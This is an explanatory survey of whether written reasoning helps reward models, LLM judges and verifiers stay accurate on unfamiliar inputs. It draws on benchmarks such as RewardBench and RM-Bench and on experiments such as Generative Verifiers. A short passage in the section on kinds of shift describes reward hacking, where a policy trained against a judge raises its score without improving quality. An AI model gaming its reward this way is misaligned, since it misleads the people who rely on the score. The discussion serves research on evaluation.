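# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning helps reward models and judges on inputs unlike their training data

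## Reward models, judges and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A reward model scores a language model's outputs, either to train that language model or to choose among its answers. A judge is a language model that evaluates an answer, or compares two, by reading and writing text. Some of these evaluators give their score immediately, while others first write out a chain of reasoning, called a rationale. Writing rationales is slow and costs money, but one of the main arguments for it is that an evaluator that reasons should stay more reliable on inputs unlike its training data. This claim is hard to test because "unlike" covers several quite different situations, and because evaluators that reason usually differ in other ways from those that don't.

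### What the scores are for

Much of the interest in reward models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) describe three stages of RLHF in *Generative Reward Models*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on instructions paired with good responses. They then sample pairs of answers from it, people mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the "policy", so that its answers score higher. The algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) − β·KL, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving.

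The same scores are useful without any training, as in best-of-N selection, where a model generates N answers to one question and the user keeps the answer with the highest score. A reward model in this role often estimates whether a solution is correct, and is then usually called a verifier. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. Judges can also replace human evaluators, who are slow and expensive, in ranking or comparing language models, a use that *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) puts first.

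All of these uses eventually take the evaluator outside its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that RLHF developers collect human preferences once, in advance, and the policy then changes during training, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers that nobody labelled. In best-of-N, users ask questions that the system's builders did not foresee. A judge trained last year and used to evaluate this month's models has to score answers that no model could write when its training data was collected.

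### Three designs, one example

One example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies to all three designs. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly states that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, because in a sealed box with a radioactive atom it is metaphorically both alive and dead until someone observes it. The second answer is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. The third repeats the false sentence and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

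A scalar reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues scored the three answers with one such model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. It scored the longer false answer, which was the worst of the three, highest at 4.66. The correct answer scored 4.48 and the other false answer 4.47.

The usual way to train a scalar reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, a statistical model from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser) at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

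−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the labelled pairs. Suppose the cat answers were training pairs. Between the first and second answers the margin is 0.01, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.502 and a loss of 0.688, almost exactly the 0.693 of a coin flip. Between the first and third the margin is −0.18, the probability falls to 0.455 and the loss rises to 0.787. A margin of 2 would bring the loss down to 0.127. The pull of each pair on the model's weights is proportional to one minus the probability, so the badly ranked pair pulls hardest (0.545) and a pair with a margin of 2 hardly pulls at all (0.119).

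This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The label records which answer was preferred but not why, so the model isn't told that the problem with the second answer is the word "entanglement". If longer answers happen to win in most of the training pairs, a model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning to reward length, and the mistake will stay hidden until it scores data in which longer answers aren't usually better.

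A verdict-token judge keeps the word-predicting layer. It takes the prompt x, two answers y1 and y2, and an instruction to reply with A or B, and it outputs a probability for each of those tokens. Mahan and colleagues train it to minimise −log π(I | x, y1, y2), where π is the judge's probability and I is the correct token. If the judge gives the token for the correct cat answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Other versions take one answer at a time and use the probability of "Yes" as its score. Both versions have to resolve the question of superposition and entanglement within the computation that produces a single token.

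A reasoning judge receives much the same input, with an instruction to think first. It samples a rationale r and then a verdict conditioned on that rationale, so the training loss has two parts:

−log π(r | x, y1, y2) − log π(I | x, y1, y2, r).

For the cat, a good rationale would state that superposition concerns one system in two states at once, whereas entanglement links two particles, and would mark the second answer wrong. The verdict would then follow text that already states the error. A bad rationale might dwell on how thorough the third answer is, and the verdict would probably follow that too. Mahan and colleagues give a real example of both tendencies, in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark" and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained reasoning judge wrote that the second answer gave three species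 when the user had asked for two, and chose the first. An untrained judge (a general model that they only prompted) wrote that the second answer's list was more comprehensive.

Preference datasets contain labels but usually no rationales, so Mahan and colleagues tried two sources of rationales for training. In one, the judge writes its own rationales, and training keeps only those that end in the correct verdict. In the other, a model, which may be stronger than the judge, is given the correct verdict and writes a justification for it. Because rationales are sampled, a judge can give the same pair of answers different verdicts on different runs. Many experiments therefore sample several rationales and combine the verdicts; Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32.

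Papers commonly call the scalar design "discriminative" and both of the others "generative", so when a generative reward model beats a discriminative one, the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. The verdict-token judge is the control for this, because it has the same output format as the reasoning judge but, like the scalar model, writes no reasoning.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

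Lin and colleagues distinguish a shift in the prompts from a shift in the answers. They isolated the prompt shift by training on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers throughout. They isolated the answer shift by keeping the prompts of a preference dataset and generating new answers with a different model. Experiments on reasoning judges rarely separate the two as cleanly, and their test inputs differ from the training data in five main ways.

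The first is difficulty, as when a verifier trained on school-level mathematics has to check competition problems, whose solutions are also longer and have more places to go wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that verifiers which score solutions step by step lose accuracy in this situation.

Testing on another preference dataset changes the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, and the people or models that chose between them, all at once. Lin and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on five others, and describe the result as a mixture of shifts. Lower accuracy in such a test can come from disagreement among labellers rather than from the judge. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy ceiling for some older preference sets at 60 to 70 percent for this reason.

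Moving to another subject, say from mathematics to law, changes the knowledge a judge needs. The survey describes a small version of this, in which researchers took a reward model trained on general preference data and gave it randomly generated multiplications of large numbers. Its scores varied far more than they did on familiar material.

Surface features such as length, formatting or language can also change while the substance stays the same. The survey cites *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine and colleagues, 2023), which tested a reward model with 72.3 percent accuracy on familiar data. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy to 70.3 percent, and replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7 percent. The second result is harder to interpret because random words can make an answer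 worse as well as change its surface features.

The last kind of shift arises when a policy trains against the judge. Unlike the other four, it depends on the judge's weaknesses, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the judge overrates. When the score rises but the quality it should measure does not, this is called reward hacking.

### Four benchmarks

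Most of the evidence comes from a few public test sets. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts in four sections (358 for chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning). Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and an evaluator gets a point when it scores the better one higher. Lambert and colleagues took much of the material from existing evaluation sets.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the original RewardBench. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

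In RM-Bench, the same language model usually writes both the correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and each comes in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. The "hard" score measures accuracy on comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The best model overall in 2024 scored 46.6 percent on these comparisons, below chance.

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one objectively right and one wrong. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors.

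The early scores on these sets are out of date. The leading model of 2024 averaged 70.1 percent across RM-Bench, while a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 88.2 percent. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can perform much worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage of base model from the policy's, regardless of the reward model's benchmark score.

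### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the evaluator's training data, so the same test set can be out-of-distribution for one evaluator and not for another. Lambert and colleagues describe the queries in RewardBench as "out-of-distribution", and many later papers treat the benchmark that way. The mathematics part of RewardBench takes its wrong solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset of step-by-step solutions with human labels. These solutions are unlike the training data of a judge trained on chat preferences, but close to that of ThinkPRM, a verifier whose training data includes PRM800K. A single "out-of-distribution" score on RewardBench therefore averages over sections that differ from the evaluator's training data to different degrees.

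Pretraining makes it harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Every evaluator here starts from a base model trained on a huge amount of text, which its developers seldom disclose. Lin and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. A base model may have been trained on the problems in a public benchmark, or on discussions of them, before anyone fine-tuned it to judge. Using previously unreleased prompts, as RewardBench 2 does, reduces this risk, but only for models trained before the benchmark came out. In practice, "out-of-distribution" nearly always means unlike the fine-tuning data, whether or not the pretraining data included similar text.

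### What a fair test must hold equal

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two judges to written reasoning only if both judges have the same base model, labels, output format and amount of computation at inference (when the judge is in use).

The base model matters because an evaluator inherits its knowledge. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on even different versions within one model family had different strengths. Using the same base model for both judges also partly addresses the pretraining problem, since they then share the same pretraining data.

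Studies often compare judges and reward models trained on different amounts of labeled data. Wu and colleagues trained their judge on 20,000 examples and compared it with models including Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3 base models with 20 million annotations. Rationales written by a stronger model also carry information that a bare A or B does not, so two judges trained on identical verdict labels may still have learned from unequal data.

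Output format includes whether a model gives a number or a word, and whether it scores answers singly or compares them side by side. The second difference can change the accuracy expected by chance. Under JudgeBench's two-order rule, a judge that guesses A or B independently each time is right in both orders for one pair in four. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so its scores are the same in either order and random scoring would be right for one pair in two.

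Computation is the hardest factor to equalise, because producing a rationale requires more of it. A scalar score takes a single pass through the model, while a rationale takes hundreds of tokens and a vote over 32 rationales takes about 32 times as many. Wu and colleagues come close to equalising the other three factors. Their 8-billion-parameter model can give its verdict in the first token or after a rationale, using the same weights. Its average score across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench is 77.6 percent when the verdict comes first and 84.2 percent when it follows a rationale. However, the final stage of training rewarded only verdicts that followed a rationale, and the gap could be due to the extra computation as much as to the rationale's content.

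## Why written reasoning might carry over to new inputs, and why it might not

Suppose a judge trained on school algebra has to check an eight-line solution to an olympiad problem. It has probably never seen a solution like this, but many of the lines may be ordinary steps, such as expanding a bracket or dividing both sides by a quantity that could be zero. A judge that writes a rationale can check one line at a time, and each check may resemble something in its training data even if the whole solution doesn't. It can then base its verdict on the checks it has written down. A judge that answers immediately has no written intermediate results, so it may rely more on surface patterns that went with correct solutions in training, such as length or a confident tone.

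Written reasoning might not carry over to new inputs because the judge also learned to write rationales from data. When a solution is unfamiliar, the judge may choose the wrong checks or carry them out badly, and its rationale can still be just as fluent. The verdict also may not follow from the rationale.

Several groups have tested these ideas on small models and artificial tasks, which let them control exactly what the training data contains. The models in these experiments solve problems rather than judge answers.

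### Familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained models on the same problems in two formats, one with only the final answer and one with worked steps. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of integers, with training at complexity levels 4 and 16 and testing at level 10. Another was to count the paths to a given position when some positions are forbidden, with training at levels 20 and 40 and testing at level 30. For both tasks, the models were six-layer transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained from scratch.

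On the subsequence task, the model trained on answers alone scored 97 percent at familiar lengths and 14 percent at the new length. The model trained with worked steps scored 99.5 and 75 percent. On path counting, accuracy fell from 83 to 21 percent without steps and from 100 to 81 percent with them. Even with 10 million training examples, the answers-only models reached only about 30 percent at new lengths. Wang and colleagues also deleted steps at random from the worked examples, and models trained on more complete chains generalised better.

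Answers-only models were nearly perfect in-distribution only on the subsequence task, though the abstract describes them that way in general. In a third task, a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct model had to recover linear equations from observed values and then apply them. Trained on answers alone, it scored 39 and 49 percent on familiar problems in the two versions of this task, so it had never learned them well. The shift in the other two tasks was also fairly mild, because the test length lay between the two training lengths, whereas a judge that moves on to harder problems has to go beyond its training range.

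In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) did test longer problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, to apply sequences of operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to strings of symbols. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
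|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| One step | Answer only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | Answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Written steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three and five steps | Answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

In another test, "reverse" appeared in training only as a one-step problem. The model still solved 87.1 percent of nine-step problems when it wrote out its steps, compared with 5.5 percent when it didn't.

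Liang and colleagues also offer a theory of why this works. They assume that training covers every kind of step the new task needs, though never the whole task, and that the text written so far contains everything the next step requires. If the task has T steps of k tokens each, they prove that

error on the whole task ≤ C · k · (error on step 1 + … + error on step T),

where "error" is the average loss and C is a constant that doesn't depend on T. In words, a model that is good at every step will be good at a new combination of them, although the sum gains a term with each extra step. When the steps themselves differ from those in training, the bound gains a further term for each step, which measures how far the model's performance can differ between the two kinds of data.

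The bound is loose, however. It falls below the maximum possible loss only if k times the summed error is less than log 2, or about 0.69. With 20-token steps, the summed error would have to be less than 0.035. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but can't be used to predict a judge's accuracy. The assumption about the text written so far seems to matter in practice. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4 to 67.6 percent.

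### Fluent steps that fail

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. Their models transformed short strings of letters using two kinds of operation. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each training example applied two operations in a row and included the string produced by the first.

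Small models trained from scratch scored 100 percent on combinations they had seen but 0.01 percent on a new combination of the same two operations, even though their written steps were all correct. For example, a model asked to apply the letter replacement twice to APPL would correctly write NCCY and then fail to turn it back into APPL. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the most similar pattern from training, which was a replacement followed by a move. Models trained only on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace" showed the opposite mismatch, with the wrong intermediate string but the right answer every time. Their answers were right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

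Changes in length and format hurt accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings never solved three-letter or five-letter ones. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the task did little better. LLaMA3-8B got 8.5 percent of new combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 percent, and both failed almost completely on one-step and three-step problems after training on two-step ones. Adding 5 percent noise to the queries cut accuracy from 100 percent to 32.3 percent for LLaMA3-8B and 10.0 percent for Qwen3-14B.

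Liang and colleagues' model could recombine operations when these models couldn't, likely because its training data was more varied. With the two operations used here, there are only four ordered pairs, and training covered three of them. In the example above, every training problem that began with a replacement continued with a move, so a model could learn "after a replacement comes a move" and ignore the second instruction. That shortcut is much less likely to work with five operations in sequences of three. Zhao and colleagues also found that the failure was easy to repair, since models generally picked up new combinations quickly when these made up roughly 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data. Their main comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, not between models with and without written steps. It therefore shows that written reasoning can fail badly on new inputs, but not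 that answering at once would have done better.

The difficulty of the training examples matters too, particularly for judges that learn only from whether their verdicts were right. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. They rewarded the correct final answer and the required format but gave no guidance on the steps. After training only on the hardest problems, at complexity 15, the model solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent. Training on a mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6 percent at complexity 15, so the model had learned a procedure that worked on harder problems than those it trained on.

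Two other experiments test whether the content of the steps matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on the written steps of a formal solver. Models trained on steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike the training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the opposite for grade-school mathematics, where models trained on correct steps generalised far better to longer problems than models trained on steps swapped between problems. The model trained on swapped steps still answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly, even though all the steps it wrote belonged to other problems. Even with correct training steps, the share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5 percent on problems with 15 operations to 31.6 percent on problems with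 23. Half of the invalid reasoning at 23 operations passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. Some of the benefit of a rationale may therefore come from the extra computation, and a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the judge did the check it describes.

### How errors add up

Even a judge that actually carries out every check will sometimes get one wrong. Suppose each check is right with probability 0.95, errors are independent, and the verdict is right only if every check is. The probability of a correct verdict is then 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, with four checks and 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, with eight.

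This describes a judge checking a correct solution, which it rejects after a single false alarm. The judge accepts a solution with one faulty line only if it misses the fault (probability 0.05) and raises no false alarm on the other seven lines (0.95⁷, about 0.70), which happens 3.5 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, a judge that checks line by line becomes too strict as solutions get longer, even though it is equally good at every line.

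Real errors may build up faster than this. In Liang and colleagues' table, the model trained on three-step problems got 99.3 percent of them right. If its accuracy per step had stayed the same, it would have solved about 98 percent of nine-step problems, but it solved 79.3 percent. For the model trained on single steps, the same calculation gives 77 percent, but it solved 22.3 percent. Later steps may be harder, or one mistake may make the next more likely. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) describes two ways errors can grow in a simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems step by step. Uncorrected errors can accumulate, so that the squared error grows quadratically with the number of steps, or each step can magnify the existing error, so that it grows exponentially. When each training problem came with few examples,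 adding more worked steps to the training data at first made long chains worse.

Majority voting can correct errors that are independent from one rationale to the next. If a single rationale gives the right verdict with probability 0.66 on every input, a majority of 31 independent rationales is right about 97 percent of the time. If the judge is instead always right on 66 percent of inputs and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstands some theorem, a single rationale is just as accurate on average, but voting never changes the verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the error rate of a large vote approaches the share of cases where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

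Votes from one model tend to have correlated errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and by the same formula 32 are worth 3.1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from the same model. At those correlations, any number of votes is worth fewer than two independent ones.

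Reasoning can make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models were wrong less often when they reasoned, but their wrong answers were more often the same one. When a solver answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. A judge that chooses between A and B doesn't have that advantage, because all its wrong votes go to the same option.

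### From solving to judging

The positive results can transfer only if a judgement breaks down into checks that the judge already knows how to make. The judge also has to work out what those checks are, whereas Liang and colleagues' prompts listed the operations to perform. A judge can at least go through a mathematical proof line by line, but it may have no list of checks for deciding which of two poems is better. It also has to base its verdict on what it found. Pretraining probably helps, since a judge built on a large language model has already seen many kinds of reasoning that a small model trained from scratch has not.

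Judging may also need written steps less than solving does. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a transformer of fixed depth can't always find the end of a long chain of links in one step. A judge that receives the full path only has to confirm that each link exists, and it can check all the links at once. When a solution shows its working, a scalar model can read it too, so the advantage of a rationale could be much smaller than in these experiments.

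Experiments on judges can test these arguments. If rationales help by breaking a judgement into familiar checks, a reasoning judge's lead over a verdict-token judge with the same base model and labels should grow as problems get harder, and should be larger in mathematics and code than in matters of taste. The lead should shrink in subjects that need checks the judge never learned. If rationales mostly imitate training text, the lead should shrink on any unfamiliar input, even while the rationales still read well. Replacing a rationale with one written for another problem should lower accuracy if the content matters, but make little difference if the benefit comes from extra computation. Judges that check line by line should reject a larger share of correct solutions as the solutions get longer. Voting across several rationales should help on inputs where a single rationale is usually right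 and do harm where it is usually wrong, so its benefit should level off after relatively few votes.

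## Verifiers trained on easy problems and tested on harder ones

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a judge that reasons line by line copes better with harder mathematics problems. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned small Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on easy problems as scalar, verdict-token and reasoning verifiers, then compared them on harder ones. In a later talk, Zhang and colleagues gave their hypothesis as "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification".

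### How the reasoning verifier learned to check

The main training set was GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable Google model, wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, and an automatic checker labeled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. Zhang and colleagues kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. The scalar verifier and the verdict-token verifier needed only these labels.

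The reasoning verifier also needed rationales, which Zhang and colleagues generated by asking Gemini to check each solution. They gave Gemini a second solution that reached the correct answer and told it to use that solution to find any erroneous step, a method called reference-guided grading. Without the second solution, many bad rationales would have ended in the right verdict, because guessing is right half the time. They then dropped every rationale with a wrong verdict. They also dropped all the rationales for a solution unless more than half of the verdicts matched the automatic checker's, because the checker sometimes rejected correct answers and some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

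The verifier was never given a reference solution, in training or in testing. But Gemini's prompt had labelled the reference "Expected Answer", and in many of the published examples the trained verifier writes its own "Expected Answer" for each step and compares it with the solution, so it partly solves the problem again. If it catches errors this way, it should do worse on problems it can't solve.

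Zhang and colleagues also trained the reasoning verifier to solve problems, by minimising

L = L(verify) + λ · L(solve),

where L(verify) is the usual next-token loss on rationales and verdicts, L(solve) is the same loss on correct solutions, and λ was 1/4 for GSM8K. The verdict-token verifier had this joint training too, but the scalar verifier did not.

In use, the reasoning verifier writes K rationales for each solution and averages the resulting probabilities of "Yes":

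r = (1/K) · Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, rationale k), with K = 32.

If 24 of 32 rationales lead to a "Yes" with probability 0.99 and the other eight with probability 0.01, the score is about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it is an average. Averaging is particularly useful for best-of-N selection, which depends on the ranking of solutions. With a single rationale, most scores are probably close to 0 or 1, so the accepted solutions are hard to rank. Averaging 32 rationales gives a finer scale.

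### Longer lists and harder problems

The simplest test changed only the length of the input. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and another was to sort the words alphabetically. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words, then judged lists of six words for the letter task and five for the sorting task. A program wrote the training rationales, so they contained no mistakes. For the proposed ordering "apple, courage, cell", the rationale shows that the words match the original list and that "apple" comes before "courage", but that "courage" and "cell" are in the wrong order.

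Gemma-2B solved 5 percent of these problems with a single attempt, averaged over the two tasks. When the reasoning verifier chose among 32 attempts, the average rose to 45.3 percent, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. Unlike most real judging tasks, these tasks come close to the conditions that Liang and colleagues assumed in their theory, because a longer list only needs more checks of the same kinds.

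In a test further from their training data, the verifiers trained on GSM8K chose among 32 Gemini solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The abstract of the conference version reports that accuracy improved from 28 to 44.6 percent. The 28 percent is Gemini's accuracy with one solution and no verifier, so the improvement includes the gain from drawing 32 solutions and having some way to choose among them. Measuring what the rationales added requires comparing the three verifiers on the same solutions.

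Zhang and colleagues plot the MATH500 results of the scalar and verdict-token verifiers but don't print the values. The plot's axis begins at around 35 percent, which suggests that the scalar verifier already achieved a good part of the improvement. They report that the reasoning verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. The ratio was only 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.5 on the longer word lists. Across the tasks, the verdict-token verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better. Keeping the text output therefore made little difference on its own, and most of the lead came with the rationales.

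The contrast between 1.2 and 6.4 is the paper's best evidence that reasoning helps more on unfamiliar problems, but the ratio can exaggerate the advantage. Where the scalar verifier's accuracy barely rises with more solutions, even a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in the number of solutions. The advantage was also smaller when Zhang and colleagues combined each verifier with self-consistency, a method that samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. When they weighted each solution's vote by its verifier score, the reasoning verifier needed 2.5 times fewer solutions than the scalar one.

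Zhang and colleagues do report the scalar results for four mathematics subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They again trained the verifiers only on grade-school problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Subject | Reasoning verifier | Scalar verifier | Lead of reasoning over scalar | One solution, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 91.1 | 90.6 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
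| High-school mathematics | 76.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 52.2 |
| College mathematics | 56.1 | 53.0 | 3.1 | 47.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 53.5 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 37.9 |

In abstract algebra, the rise from 37.9 to 53.5 percent is 15.6 points, of which the scalar verifier achieved 12.1. The reasoning verifier's lead grows with difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but harder subjects also have more room for improvement. As a share of the problems left unsolved with the scalar verifier, the gain is nearly constant, at about 5 percent in the two easier subjects and 7 percent in the two harder ones. The last two subjects have only 100 test questions each, so a lead of 3.5 points amounts to three or four questions, and the table has no error bars.

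On MATH500, the reasoning verifier was ahead at all five difficulty levels and did especially well in pre-algebra, algebra and pre-calculus. Pre-algebra and algebra are close to the arithmetic in its training data, which fits the idea that rationales help when an unfamiliar problem needs familiar checks.

Scalar verifiers can also carry over to harder problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) trained reward models to score each step of a solution on the easier levels of MATH, such as levels 1 to 3, and used them to evaluate solutions to harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 percent on MATH500 with such a reward model choosing among 1,024 solutions. This shift is milder than going from GSM8K to MATH, because the easy and hard problems come from the same dataset.

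### Two errors that the scalar verifier missed

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a GSM8K problem in which Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20 percent off the bundle of two. The solution uses $10 as the full price of the bundle, so it arrives at a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and a saving of $42 instead of $34. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the correct $16, marked the step as incorrect, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 rationales.

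The other example comes from MATH, which neither verifier was trained on. A line is given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and the problem asks for its slope and intercept. The solution finds the right slope, 3/2, but a simplification error gives an intercept of −23/2 instead of −13. The scalar verifier scored it 0.827. The printed rationale redoes the simplification correctly and rejects the solution, but the average score was 0.438.

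The score of 0.438 is only just below one half. If every rationale had ended in a near-certain verdict, 14 of the 32 would have accepted the solution, and a judge that wrote one rationale would have approved the error about 44 percent of the time. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring solution, whether or not its score is above one half, so a wrong solution does harm only when it outscores the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues don't give the scores of the other solutions to this problem, so we can't tell from 0.827 and 0.438 which solution each verifier would have chosen.

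The reasoning verifier sometimes reaches the right verdict with a flawed rationale. In another GSM8K example, someone spends 90 minutes of a 7.5-hour project on editing, and the solution divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12 percent. The reasoning verifier correctly marks this step wrong because the 90 minutes should be 1.5 hours, which gives 20 percent. But it also marks the previous step wrong for not converting minutes to hours, although that step did convert them. It gave the solution a score of 0.250, while the scalar verifier gave it 0.841.

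### Rationales, votes or better training data

The reasoning verifier had several advantages over the scalar one besides writing a rationale, the most obvious being that it voted across 32 rationales. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with the number of votes for all three sizes of Gemma model, and two votes were enough to beat a single rationale written without random sampling. Voting therefore accounts for some of the lead, but probably not all of it, because a verifier that wrote only one rationale could outperform the scalar verifier in college mathematics.

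Joint training is a less likely explanation, because the verdict-token verifier had it too and still did only about as well as the scalar one. Learning to solve did help with checking. When Zhang and colleagues removed the solving data, both the verdict-token verifier and the reasoning verifier got worse on the two word-list tasks and on GSM8K, although too much solving data also did harm. They didn't run this ablation on MATH, so it doesn't show how much joint training contributed on the harder problems.

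Gemini's part in the training data is harder to separate from the effect of reasoning. Gemini wrote both the solutions and the rationales, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, their method needs no model stronger than the one whose solutions it checks. But training the Gemma verifiers on those rationales was still distillation from a more capable model, whereas the other two verifiers learned only from the verdicts.

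Verifiers did better when trained on better rationales. A Gemma-7B verifier reached 91.7 percent on GSM8K when trained on rationales that Gemini wrote with a reference solution, and 87.8 percent when trained on rationales written without one. Training on several rationales per solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kept the verifier from fitting the mistakes in any single rationale.

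The trained verifiers outperformed Gemini judging without fine-tuning, even when it had the same number of votes, so they didn't simply inherit its skill as a judge. Reference solutions had helped Gemini write better rationales than it could unaided. Two comparisons are missing. One would use rationales that Gemma wrote itself. The other would train a verifier on Gemini's rationales but have it answer without writing one first, to show whether the benefit comes from learning from explanations or from writing them at test time.

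The reasoning verifier may also have had cleaner labels than the scalar verifier. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter for solutions that the checker had mislabelled only as a way of selecting rationales, and don't mention applying it to the scalar verifier's data. They did tune the scalar verifier, trying six learning rates and several settings for weight decay and dropout (two methods of limiting overfitting). The best learning rate was the lowest they tried, so a still lower one might have worked better.

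### Solving or verifying with the same computation

The 6.4-fold reduction in solutions doesn't account for the compute needed to generate rationales. Five solutions with 32 rationales each require 165 pieces of text, while the scalar verifier needs 32 solutions and 32 quick scores. If rationales and solutions are equally long, using the reasoning verifier requires about five times as much text. Part of that text comes from the smaller Gemma model and probably takes less compute to generate than Gemini's, so the difference in total compute is uncertain.

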